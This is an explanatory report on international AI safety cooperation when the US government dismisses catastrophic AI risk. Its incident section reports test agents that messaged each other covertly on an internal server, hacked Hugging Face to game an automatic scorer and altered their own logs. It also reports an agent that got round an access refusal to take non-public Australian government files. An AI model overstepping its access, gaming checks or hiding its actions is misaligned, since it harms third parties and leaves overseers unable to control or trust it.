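# Whether international AI safety cooperation can proceed when a major government rejects catastrophic AI risk

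## Catastrophic AI risk and why governments cooperate on it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. This could happen if people misuse a capable system, or if a system acts against the intent of the people who run it. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models increasingly work as agents, meaning that a user sets a task and the model carries it out on a computer with little supervision, sometimes for hours or days.

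Many governments now treat the risk as a matter for diplomacy. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements at the United Nations (UN) General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with statements from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same month, US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. American companies build many of the most capable models, so other states have to work out how much they can do about a danger that arises largely in a country whose president denies it.

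### Misuse and loss of control

The usual example of misuse is a biological weapon. Making one has always taken scarce expertise, and many more people could do it if a model supplied that expertise on request. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, raised this danger at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France, which had convened the meeting, similarly argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

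Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself onto outside computers, hide the copies from its developer and keep working after the developer switches off the original. Official definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes a stricter definition from this year's International AI Safety Report, which requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If a company lost track of its agents for a week and then stopped them, that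 would arguably be a loss of control under the European wording but at most a near miss under the stricter definition.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, classifies biological and chemical risks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. A government worried about misuse asks who can access a model and what the model will help them do, while one worried about loss of control has to examine models inside the developer's research operation that no customer has used.

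Public bodies already differ in which AI risks they address. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which draws that comparison, argues for analyzing loss of control and misuse separately, though it grants that a system outside human control could cause the same harms that people fear from misuse.

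### Why the harm crosses borders

The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, describes the United States and China as the global leaders in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all American companies. Most other states have no frontier developer to regulate, but this does little to protect them from AI developed elsewhere. An AI agent with internet access can reach a hospital or ministry abroad as easily as one nearby. A pathogen engineered with an AI model's help would spread by air travel like any other.

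Technical know-how also spreads across borders. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of its own. A country with strict rules is therefore still exposed to whatever developers elsewhere release or fail to contain. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined a call for international oversight in September 2026 because, he said, the risks cross borders and so the safeguards need cooperation. Bengio told the Security Council much the same.

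### The incidents of 2026

For years this argument rested on forecasts and laboratory tests, but in July 2026 an actual case supported it. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity exam in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The models had reduced safeguards and worked inside sandboxes, virtual computers that isolate them from the outside world. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the exam's 898 tasks.

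The trouble had begun in May, during training, when agents that had no permission to communicate started leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with the server when it broke down in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

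Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, did a smaller part.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert went off on 19 July, investigators linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

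Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. They counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 agents that went on to take part in the attack. They reported a stranger motive than most early coverage did. The agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task without solving it. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get those answers past it, and they altered logs of their own actions for the same purpose. OpenAI found that the effort was pointless because the scorer it actually used never made the check the agents were trying to defeat.

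OpenAI commissioned the outside check and limited it to 7–13 July, and Forlini notes that the company's own report left out the exact instructions its staff had given the agents. Still, the main facts come from OpenAI, which had the most reason to play them down. It called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company could still stop the test runs and lock away the model, so this was not loss of control in the sense of the 2026 report. However, for more than a week, nobody at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing to someone else's servers.

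Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that some of their models had also hacked outside organisations during testing. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story.

The next incident was in Australia, where the damage was slight and the victim was a government. An OpenAI agent was researching health spending, on which a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, gives researchers aggregate figures. When the agent was refused access, it found a way round the refusal and retrieved non-public files. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, first dated the breach to 18 July. Documents that the government tabled in parliament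 in November put it in the early hours of 19 June.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from those documents, which are unflattering to both sides. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting.

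OpenAI said the agent had taken aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Even so, it may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Marles said the government was concerned because nobody had asked the agent to do it. The episode also showed how much Australia had depended on a foreign company's willingness to report the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that in November Australia announced it would require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately.

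### How likely is a catastrophe?

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and experts interpret them very differently. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, experienced the July attack more directly than most people and drew a different lesson from it. He told the Security Council that fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. He saw the biggest risk as the unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more openness about incidents and more open-source tools.

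The best-known survey of AI researchers on catastrophic risk is getting old. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of about 50 per cent before anyone had spoken.

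Even senior AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the research behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio's as 20 per cent and LeCun's as below 0.01 per cent, a gap of at least a thousandfold. The list draws on secondary sources, and the people on it did not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, so the figures are best read as attitudes. In a more recent statement for a UN scientific panel, quoted by GDN Online, Bengio gave no probability but said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow.

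A government's choice of expert makes a large difference. A 5 per cent chance of disaster would be intolerable in any other industry. If the chance were 0.01 per cent, a minister could reasonably ask whether the precautions were worthwhile. But some precautions are useful either way. Australia, for example, would have wanted a prompt phone call in June whatever it believed about extinction.

### Which cooperation, and which refusal?

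Governments cooperate on the risk in several ways. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, compare their methods and run joint evaluations. Shared scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, give governments a common account of the evidence. Governments also issue joint declarations, which state shared aims but are not legally binding. A declaration of 21 September 2026, initiated by Finland and Norway, asks UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. Neither the United States nor China joined it, but that same month the two countries reached a narrow deal on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A large market such as the European Union can also influence foreign companies by setting conditions for selling there. In other fields, states have concluded treaties that a major power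 refused to join.

Whether cooperation can proceed without a major government therefore depends on the kind of cooperation. Scientists can assess published evidence whatever that government thinks of their conclusions. A warning line between two governments requires both to take part. Testing a model before its release requires access to the model, which the developer can give or withhold and the developer's home government may be able to block.

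In this report, a dissenting government is one that has a large share of frontier AI development and either denies catastrophic AI risk or refuses to act on it with others. A government can take one of these positions without the other. A president may call the danger imaginary while officials keep testing how useful models are to weapon makers. Another government might accept the scientific case but reject any foreign say over its companies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was rejecting an institution with authority over American developers, but not dialogue itself.

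## What the United States government rejects and what it does anyway

People who say that Washington denies AI risk can mean several things. An official might deny that an AI catastrophe is possible, or accept that it is possible but think it too unlikely to act on. An official could also take the danger seriously but oppose binding rules, believing that voluntary testing or better cyber defence would do more good. And a government could accept both the danger and the need for binding rules but refuse to give an international body any say in them.

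Other countries need to know which of these positions a government holds. A government that objects only to international bodies can still share test results and answer other governments' calls in an emergency. One that thinks the whole danger is imaginary has no safety reason to do either, though it might do both to catch hackers.

American officials have taken almost all of these positions since February 2025, sometimes more than one in a single speech. Six of their main statements line up as follows:

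| Statement | Catastrophe is possible | It is likely enough to act on | Binding rules are the remedy | An international body should have a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, Paris, 11 February 2025 | Does not say | Plays it down | Opposes "excessive" rules | Open to rules that help the industry |
| Trump, social media posts, 14 September 2026 | Denies | Denies | Denies | Does not say |
| Trump, UN General Assembly, 22 September 2026 | Mocks the idea | Urges care but no slowdown | Prefers existing law | Rejects |
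| Kratsios, UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Does not say | Sees no reason to pause | Leaves it to national lawmakers | Rejects |
| Trump, CBS interview, 8 November 2026 | Grants risks, calls them manageable | Partly accepts | Accepts some "guardrails" | Does not say |
| Trump, Asia-Pacific summit, 19 November 2026 | Grants "some bad elements" | Accepts the need for care | Opposes anything that would "stifle" AI | Rejects |

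### From Paris to Shenzhen

Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But he did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and he said the administration was not dismissing every safety concern. He also called for international regulatory regimes, provided they encouraged AI rather than stifled it.

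In India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He presented this as long-standing policy.

Trump's posts of 14 September denied that catastrophe is possible more flatly than any of the other five statements. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a long essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had broadly agreed with him. Trump answered that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), from the American broadcaster ABC News, quotes the posts at length.

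Even so, Trump boasted in the same series of posts that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that he also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the AI companies. He evidently thought these companies could do harm. In *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Basu points out that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian election interference. His use of "hoax" probably reflects whom he distrusts more than any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

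At the General Assembly eight days later, Trump again mocked people who say AI could "kill us all", according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. He also said "we have to be careful". The longest quotation is in RedState's *Trump* (2026), a partisan piece that supports him. In it, Trump promised to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice and said law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to". He rejected any "globalist scheme" of control. He also announced that the government would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

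Kratsios repeated the rejection at the Security Council the next day, but in more careful language, without saying that catastrophe was impossible. He argued that American precautions left no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to the Turkish outlet Anews. He allowed for regulation, provided each country's own representatives wrote it.

Trump softened his position on AI regulation in an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, adding that they must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, though he did not say which safeguards. He still thought the risks less serious than some experts warn, according to Refresher's *Trump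 mění postoj k umělé inteligenci*, a Czech report that draws on Reuters.

Reports of Trump's 19 November speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen disagree on a crucial point, whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "any form of robust regulation". It relied on notes from the White House press pool, the small group of reporters who follow the president and share what they hear. TASS's *US opposes global regulations on artificial intelligence, Trump says* and Anews both have "globalist regulation". The best evidence is The Daily Jagran's *APEC 2026* (2026), which has network pool video of the speech and a transcript by the Indian agency ANI that also says "globalist". Trump had used that word at the UN, and pool reporters type quickly and can mishear, so "globalist" is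 very likely right.

If Trump had said "robust", he would have been rejecting strong regulation of any kind, including by Congress, eleven days after saying he did not mind guardrails. "Globalist" removes most of that contradiction, but not all of it, because in every version he went on to oppose anything that would control or stifle the technology, which could easily include an American law.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would therefore do some "joint guardrails, the two of us". These remarks were far from calling the risk a hoax, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

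### The race with China

The administration's most important argument is about China, and it is a serious safety argument that someone who fully accepted catastrophic AI risk could agree with. It assumes that whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains a lasting military and economic advantage. If the United States slowed down alone, a rival would still build the dangerous systems, only later, and Americans would be less able to defend themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made roughly this case in October. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to address the other risks.

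But Trump also says that America leads "by a lot". If so, it could give up some of the lead to be more cautious and still be ahead. The argument rules out any slowdown only if the race is close. Altman, whose company would bear much of the burden of slowing down, thought some slowing worthwhile. He wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government for help with international coordination.

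Trump is also wrong to portray China as unregulated. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments and registration for many public-facing generative AI services. Those rules mostly aim to control content and may do little to prevent loss of control of AI. But they are binding on Chinese companies, and China is still competing in AI.

The argument is weakest where systems act against their operators' intent. Being ahead of China did not help OpenAI notice what its agents were doing to Hugging Face in July. A faster race could make such failures more likely by leaving less time for testing. Truthdig's critical essay *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) observes that once officials treat American primacy as essential to national security, they can oppose any slowdown as dangerous in itself. Hardly any evidence about the technology could then change the policy.

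The objection is to the United States slowing down alone, so it would not apply to an agreement under which China accepted the same limits. Trump now seems to see this, at least some of the time. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that on 29 September he was still asking why he would want to do anything with China when the United States was ahead. Less than two months later he was talking about joint guardrails.

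The administration's trade policy is less consistent than its speeches. If it really thought second place would be a disaster, it would probably have decided by now whether to sell American chips to China. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips. He could also accept selling none, but pointed out that China would then make its own.

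### Sovereignty

Kratsios told the Security Council, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and advised other countries to do the same for their people. Voters can remove a congressman but not an international regulator. Such a regulator would give rival governments a say over American companies, might move much more slowly than the technology, and could stay in place long after its rules stopped making sense. Kratsios had argued in India that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". Many people who worry about catastrophe would also hesitate to put one institution in charge of AI everywhere.

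This leaves out harm that starts in one country and affects people in another, as happened in the Medicare breach. If each country regulates only on behalf of its own people, nobody is responsible for the harm American systems cause Australians.

Kratsios told his Indian audience that no country could realistically be self-sufficient in AI. He said countries should buy the best technology available, and that America wanted to help. Governments that follow this advice will depend on foreign systems and have no say in how developers test them. The day before, at the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said that AI's future could not be left to a handful of countries or "the whims of a few billionaires."

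The administration has also objected to separate state AI rules. In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace what he saw as 50 different state regimes, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). There are decent reasons to want a single national rule, but ten months later he was dismissing the need for any new guardrails, so he was asking the states to give way to a standard that he did not want to be very strict.

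Objections based on sovereignty are about who holds authority, but much international cooperation, such as a shared scientific report, doesn't transfer any authority.

### Suspicion of the companies

Asked about the warnings from AI executives on 14 September, Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many leading companies were begging the government to regulate them, and he suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had also said in Paris that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

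A compulsory safety evaluation that costs several million dollars is a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business, and volunteers who publish a model for free might be unable to pay for it. Regulation has had similar effects in other industries. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, has described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also linked the September warnings to the coming election and to growing competition from open-source AI.

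Trump's version fits poorly with Vance's. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Taken literally, this means the rules would ruin the companies, while Vance's theory depends on the companies profiting from them.

The companies do have commercial interests, and nobody should accept a draft law from Anthropic on trust. But those interests differ. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in the Oval Office that a patchwork of state AI laws could make America lose the AI race. Sacks made the same case at the meeting, and Trump decided to act by executive order. Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation* describes the episode. Nvidia's business depends on companies building more data centres, and Huang has called the risks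 of AI overblown. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning because of his commercial motive should dismiss Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

Some of the September evidence is also hard to explain as a scheme for profit. OpenAI said on 28 September that it had delayed its latest model because its own researchers had safety concerns. The delay was costly, though a sceptic could call it good publicity. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The administration's critics also include people who dislike the industry. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, planned a joint event to call for "pro-human" AI. Bannon complained that the "Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers and were only now admitting it.

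Vance's suspicion is a good reason to write rules carefully, for example by exempting small developers or having people outside the industry draft them, but it has no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

### Existing law

The administration's last main reason is that the government already has the powers it needs. Hacking is a crime whether a person or a program does it, and consumer-protection law applies to AI companies as it does to everyone else. Laws written for one kind of technology can go out of date within a year, while general laws still apply as technology changes. Trump told the General Assembly that he had already used the Justice Department "very powerfully" on this subject, but he did not identify the case.

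Although the US president calls AI takeover a hoax, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing powers to investigate AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The FTC, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research organisation that helped to examine the Hugging Face attack. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported in early October that formal demands were due within weeks.

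Existing legal powers may not suit this problem. The main American hacking statute targets people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would still have to find someone with the necessary intent. Existing law also acts mostly after harm has occurred. The threat of fines or prison can make a company careful about ordinary damage, but no company could compensate for mass deaths, and after a lasting loss of control over AI there might be no court able to hear the case.

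Investigating METR could also make outside researchers less willing to study a company's failures, because doing so might expose them to a federal investigation. Outside researchers produced much of what the public knows about the July attack.

### What the government does anyway

CAISI, the government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department. Its first agreements with developers date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give what was then the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The arrangement continued after a new president took office and the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

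In September 2025, seven months after Vance's speech in Paris, OpenAI described some useful safety work by CAISI. CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws looked useless to an attacker by themselves because other protections blocked them. But when the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

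CAISI has no power to stop a release, though, and developers take part voluntarily. Its work also serves the race with China. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek much easier to hijack than American ones. CAISI also gives much less attention to loss of control than to misuse.

When Kratsios defended the American record at the Security Council, he put the testing of new models first. He also mentioned cybersecurity clearinghouses, which coordinate the repair of software flaws, and official guidance on how existing law applies to harmful uses of AI. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction can still support clearinghouses, because AI models now find such flaws quickly and the software's owners need to be told. Clearinghouses would also help against an AI system that broke into computers on its own.

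The White House prefers voluntary commitments from AI companies to regulation. On 29 September it hosted industry leaders for lunch and presented an accord on their responsibilities to the American people. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan found no penalties or deadlines in the one-page accord. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, apparently without consequences.

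That day Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "super intelligence" the official term for AI in most government documents. Elsewhere the word means AI far more capable than people, which is the subject of many of the warnings. When American officials say they are racing to lead in superintelligence, they may now mean only that they want to sell more chatbots. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

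On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan points out that it has no budget or legal authority.

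The group has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government's role should be. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other AI failures, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The administration seems to have recognised that it might not hear about the next incident in time, which was also Australia's complaint.

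Clayton, at least, talks as if the danger is real. He called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and said that with such a thing "you better get your arms around it". Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the group suggests that it will worry more about foreign adversaries than about American models misbehaving on their own, but its report will be better evidence of its priorities.

The government has also been willing to coerce a developer. ABC News reports that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Whatever their motives, officials restricted a frontier model without a new AI law.

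In practice, the government acts as if misuse were a real danger and incidents were worth tracking. But it does so through voluntary agreements and presidential orders, which this president or the next could quickly end. Foreign governments therefore have American experts to work with, but no assurance that those experts will still have their jobs, or permission to talk, next year.

### What changed in the autumn

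Between mid-September and late November, Trump went from denying the danger to saying the technology might be "too super". There are several plausible causes for this change, but headlines overstate the evidence for most of them.

The summer's incidents cannot alone explain the change, because Trump called the danger a hoax nearly two months after the public learned of the Hugging Face attack. Later events fit the timing better. Australia disclosed the Medicare breach on 23 September, and KJZZ reports that growing technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. But KJZZ only mentions the outages alongside his announcement of joint guardrails, and does not show that they led to it.

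The companies' warnings clearly backfired at first. Amodei's essay provoked the hoax posts, and on 29 September, when Trump had Amodei and other executives to lunch, he was still promising that he would "never stifle" AI. The accord and the task force followed almost immediately, so the warnings may have persuaded the White House that it needed to show it was acting, though they do not seem to have persuaded Trump that Amodei was right.

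Public opinion was a problem for him. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) describes AI as a political liability before the midterm elections, with voters worried about data centres, jobs and their children's education. None of these worries is mainly about catastrophe. Trust in AI was also already low in 2025, when an Edelman poll reported by IBTimes UK put it at 32 per cent in the United States and 87 per cent in China, so low trust cannot easily explain a change of tone in November 2026.

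The elections of 3 November are the strongest explanation, and a simple one. Trump's party lost, and the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so any AI law will need their votes. Five days after the vote, CBS broadcast the interview in which he accepted guardrails and offered to work with Democrats. The election result probably explains much of what he said in that interview.

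That explanation is incomplete. Trump told the UN "we have to be careful" six weeks before the vote, and the agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents and the creation of the task force also preceded it. Nor has he blamed AI for the defeat. Deschide.md's *Trump, despre trilaterala istorică de la Shenzhen*, a Romanian-language report that cites CBS, says he attributed the losses to his name not being on the ballot. He hardly changed his position on data centres, which had drawn voters' most direct complaints. At the press conference on 20 November, he told communities to make the builders pay but not to shut them out.

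The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025. *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg that draws on Reuters, links the fall to investors' fear that Congress would now regulate AI. If Trump had been trying to calm those investors, he would have promised fewer guardrails, so he was either responding to something else or trying to make whatever came next sound mild.

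Diplomacy may explain the joint guardrails better than domestic politics does. Trump had just returned from a summit that produced few firm results, and an agreement with Xi on AI gave him something to announce. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. The newspaper is Chinese state-owned, but Trump's own remarks fit this reading. He offered guardrails and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" in the same press conference.

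Trump remained opposed to giving an international body a say throughout the autumn, as firmly in Shenzhen as in New York. He was prepared to make an arrangement with China, the one country he regards as a serious competitor, but his phrase "the two of us" left out everyone else.

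## When one country's refusal defeats cooperation

Whether other governments can cooperate without the United States depends partly on what they are trying to produce together. Safety from an AI catastrophe is largely what economists call a public good, something that everyone can enjoy and that one country can use without leaving less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease.

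The usual problem with public goods is free riding, which here means benefiting from other people's safety efforts without contributing. A developer that delays a model for extra testing bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. Governments face the same temptation. If enough of them free ride, the world ends up with less safety than they would all have been willing to help provide.

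### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets what the largest contributor provides, as when several people try for a prize and one success wins it for all of them.

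Suppose that three countries make efforts of 8, 6 and 5, and that the country making the largest effort then stops:

| Rule | Formula | Amount at first | Amount after the largest contributor stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 19 | 11 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 5 | 0 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 6 |

The benefits of joint testing are mostly additive. When institutes in several countries test the same model, each finds some flaws that the others missed. If one institute drops out, the others find fewer flaws, but the ones they do find are still worth knowing about. This assumes that developers in the country that drops out still give the remaining institutes access to their models. Otherwise, those institutes could be left testing only less dangerous models.

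Safety research is closer to a best-shot problem, in which one success can be enough. If one team works out how to tell when a model is deceiving its operators and publishes the method, everyone can use it, and other teams making the same discovery would add little. Blomquist and colleagues note that such knowledge tends to spread even when a company restricts it for a while, partly because AI researchers are used to publishing openly. Other countries can therefore do useful research without the dissenting government, though they would lack its funding and perhaps its best scientists.

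Rivals may be willing to share some of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete but collaborate on aviation safety, and argues that some AI safety advances offer similarly little competitive edge. Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious because some safety methods also make models more capable, or need a very capable model to work, so a government may want to keep them secret. Discovering a safety method is a best-shot problem, but getting everyone to adopt it is much more like a weakest-link problem, because a published method protects people only from the systems of developers who use it.

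Restraint in development is the clearest example of a weakest-link problem. If nine developers hold back a system they cannot control and the tenth releases it, the restraint of the nine achieves very little.

Hirshleifer's main result was that people fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and further short under best shot. This is because nobody can free ride under the weakest-link rule. A country that cuts its effort from 5 to 4 lowers everyone's safety to 4, including its own. Under best shot, each country can hope that another will do the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people choose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly supported it.

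But the weakest-link result depends on every government wanting the public good. A government that expects no catastrophe sees no loss in cutting its effort to zero, and because the lowest effort sets the level for everyone, no one then gets the good. Restraint should therefore be comparatively easy to arrange among governments that all fear the danger, but extremely hard if a government with frontier developers does not.

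### Agreements that enforce themselves

Even governments that agree about the danger have to stop each other from free riding, and no world authority can make them keep an agreement. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for self-enforcing agreements, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simplified example, ten equal states can each make a contribution that costs 10 and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 3. Each contribution produces 30 in benefits for a cost of 10, so the states as a group gain most if all ten contribute. But a state acting alone would spend 10 to get back 3, so it won't contribute.

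States that sign an agreement decide together whether to contribute, and do so only if it leaves them better off as a group. If *k* states contribute, each of them gets 3*k* − 10, and each outsider gets 3*k* without contributing. Three members would each lose 1, so they would not contribute. Four would each gain 2. If one of the four left, it would get nothing because the other three would stop contributing, so all four stay.

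The six outsiders gain 12 each. A fifth member would gain only 5, so they stay outside. If all ten joined, each would gain 20, but that agreement would not last. A state that left would gain 27, because the other nine would still find it worthwhile to continue. The agreement therefore settles at four members, and the world gains 80 out of a possible 200.

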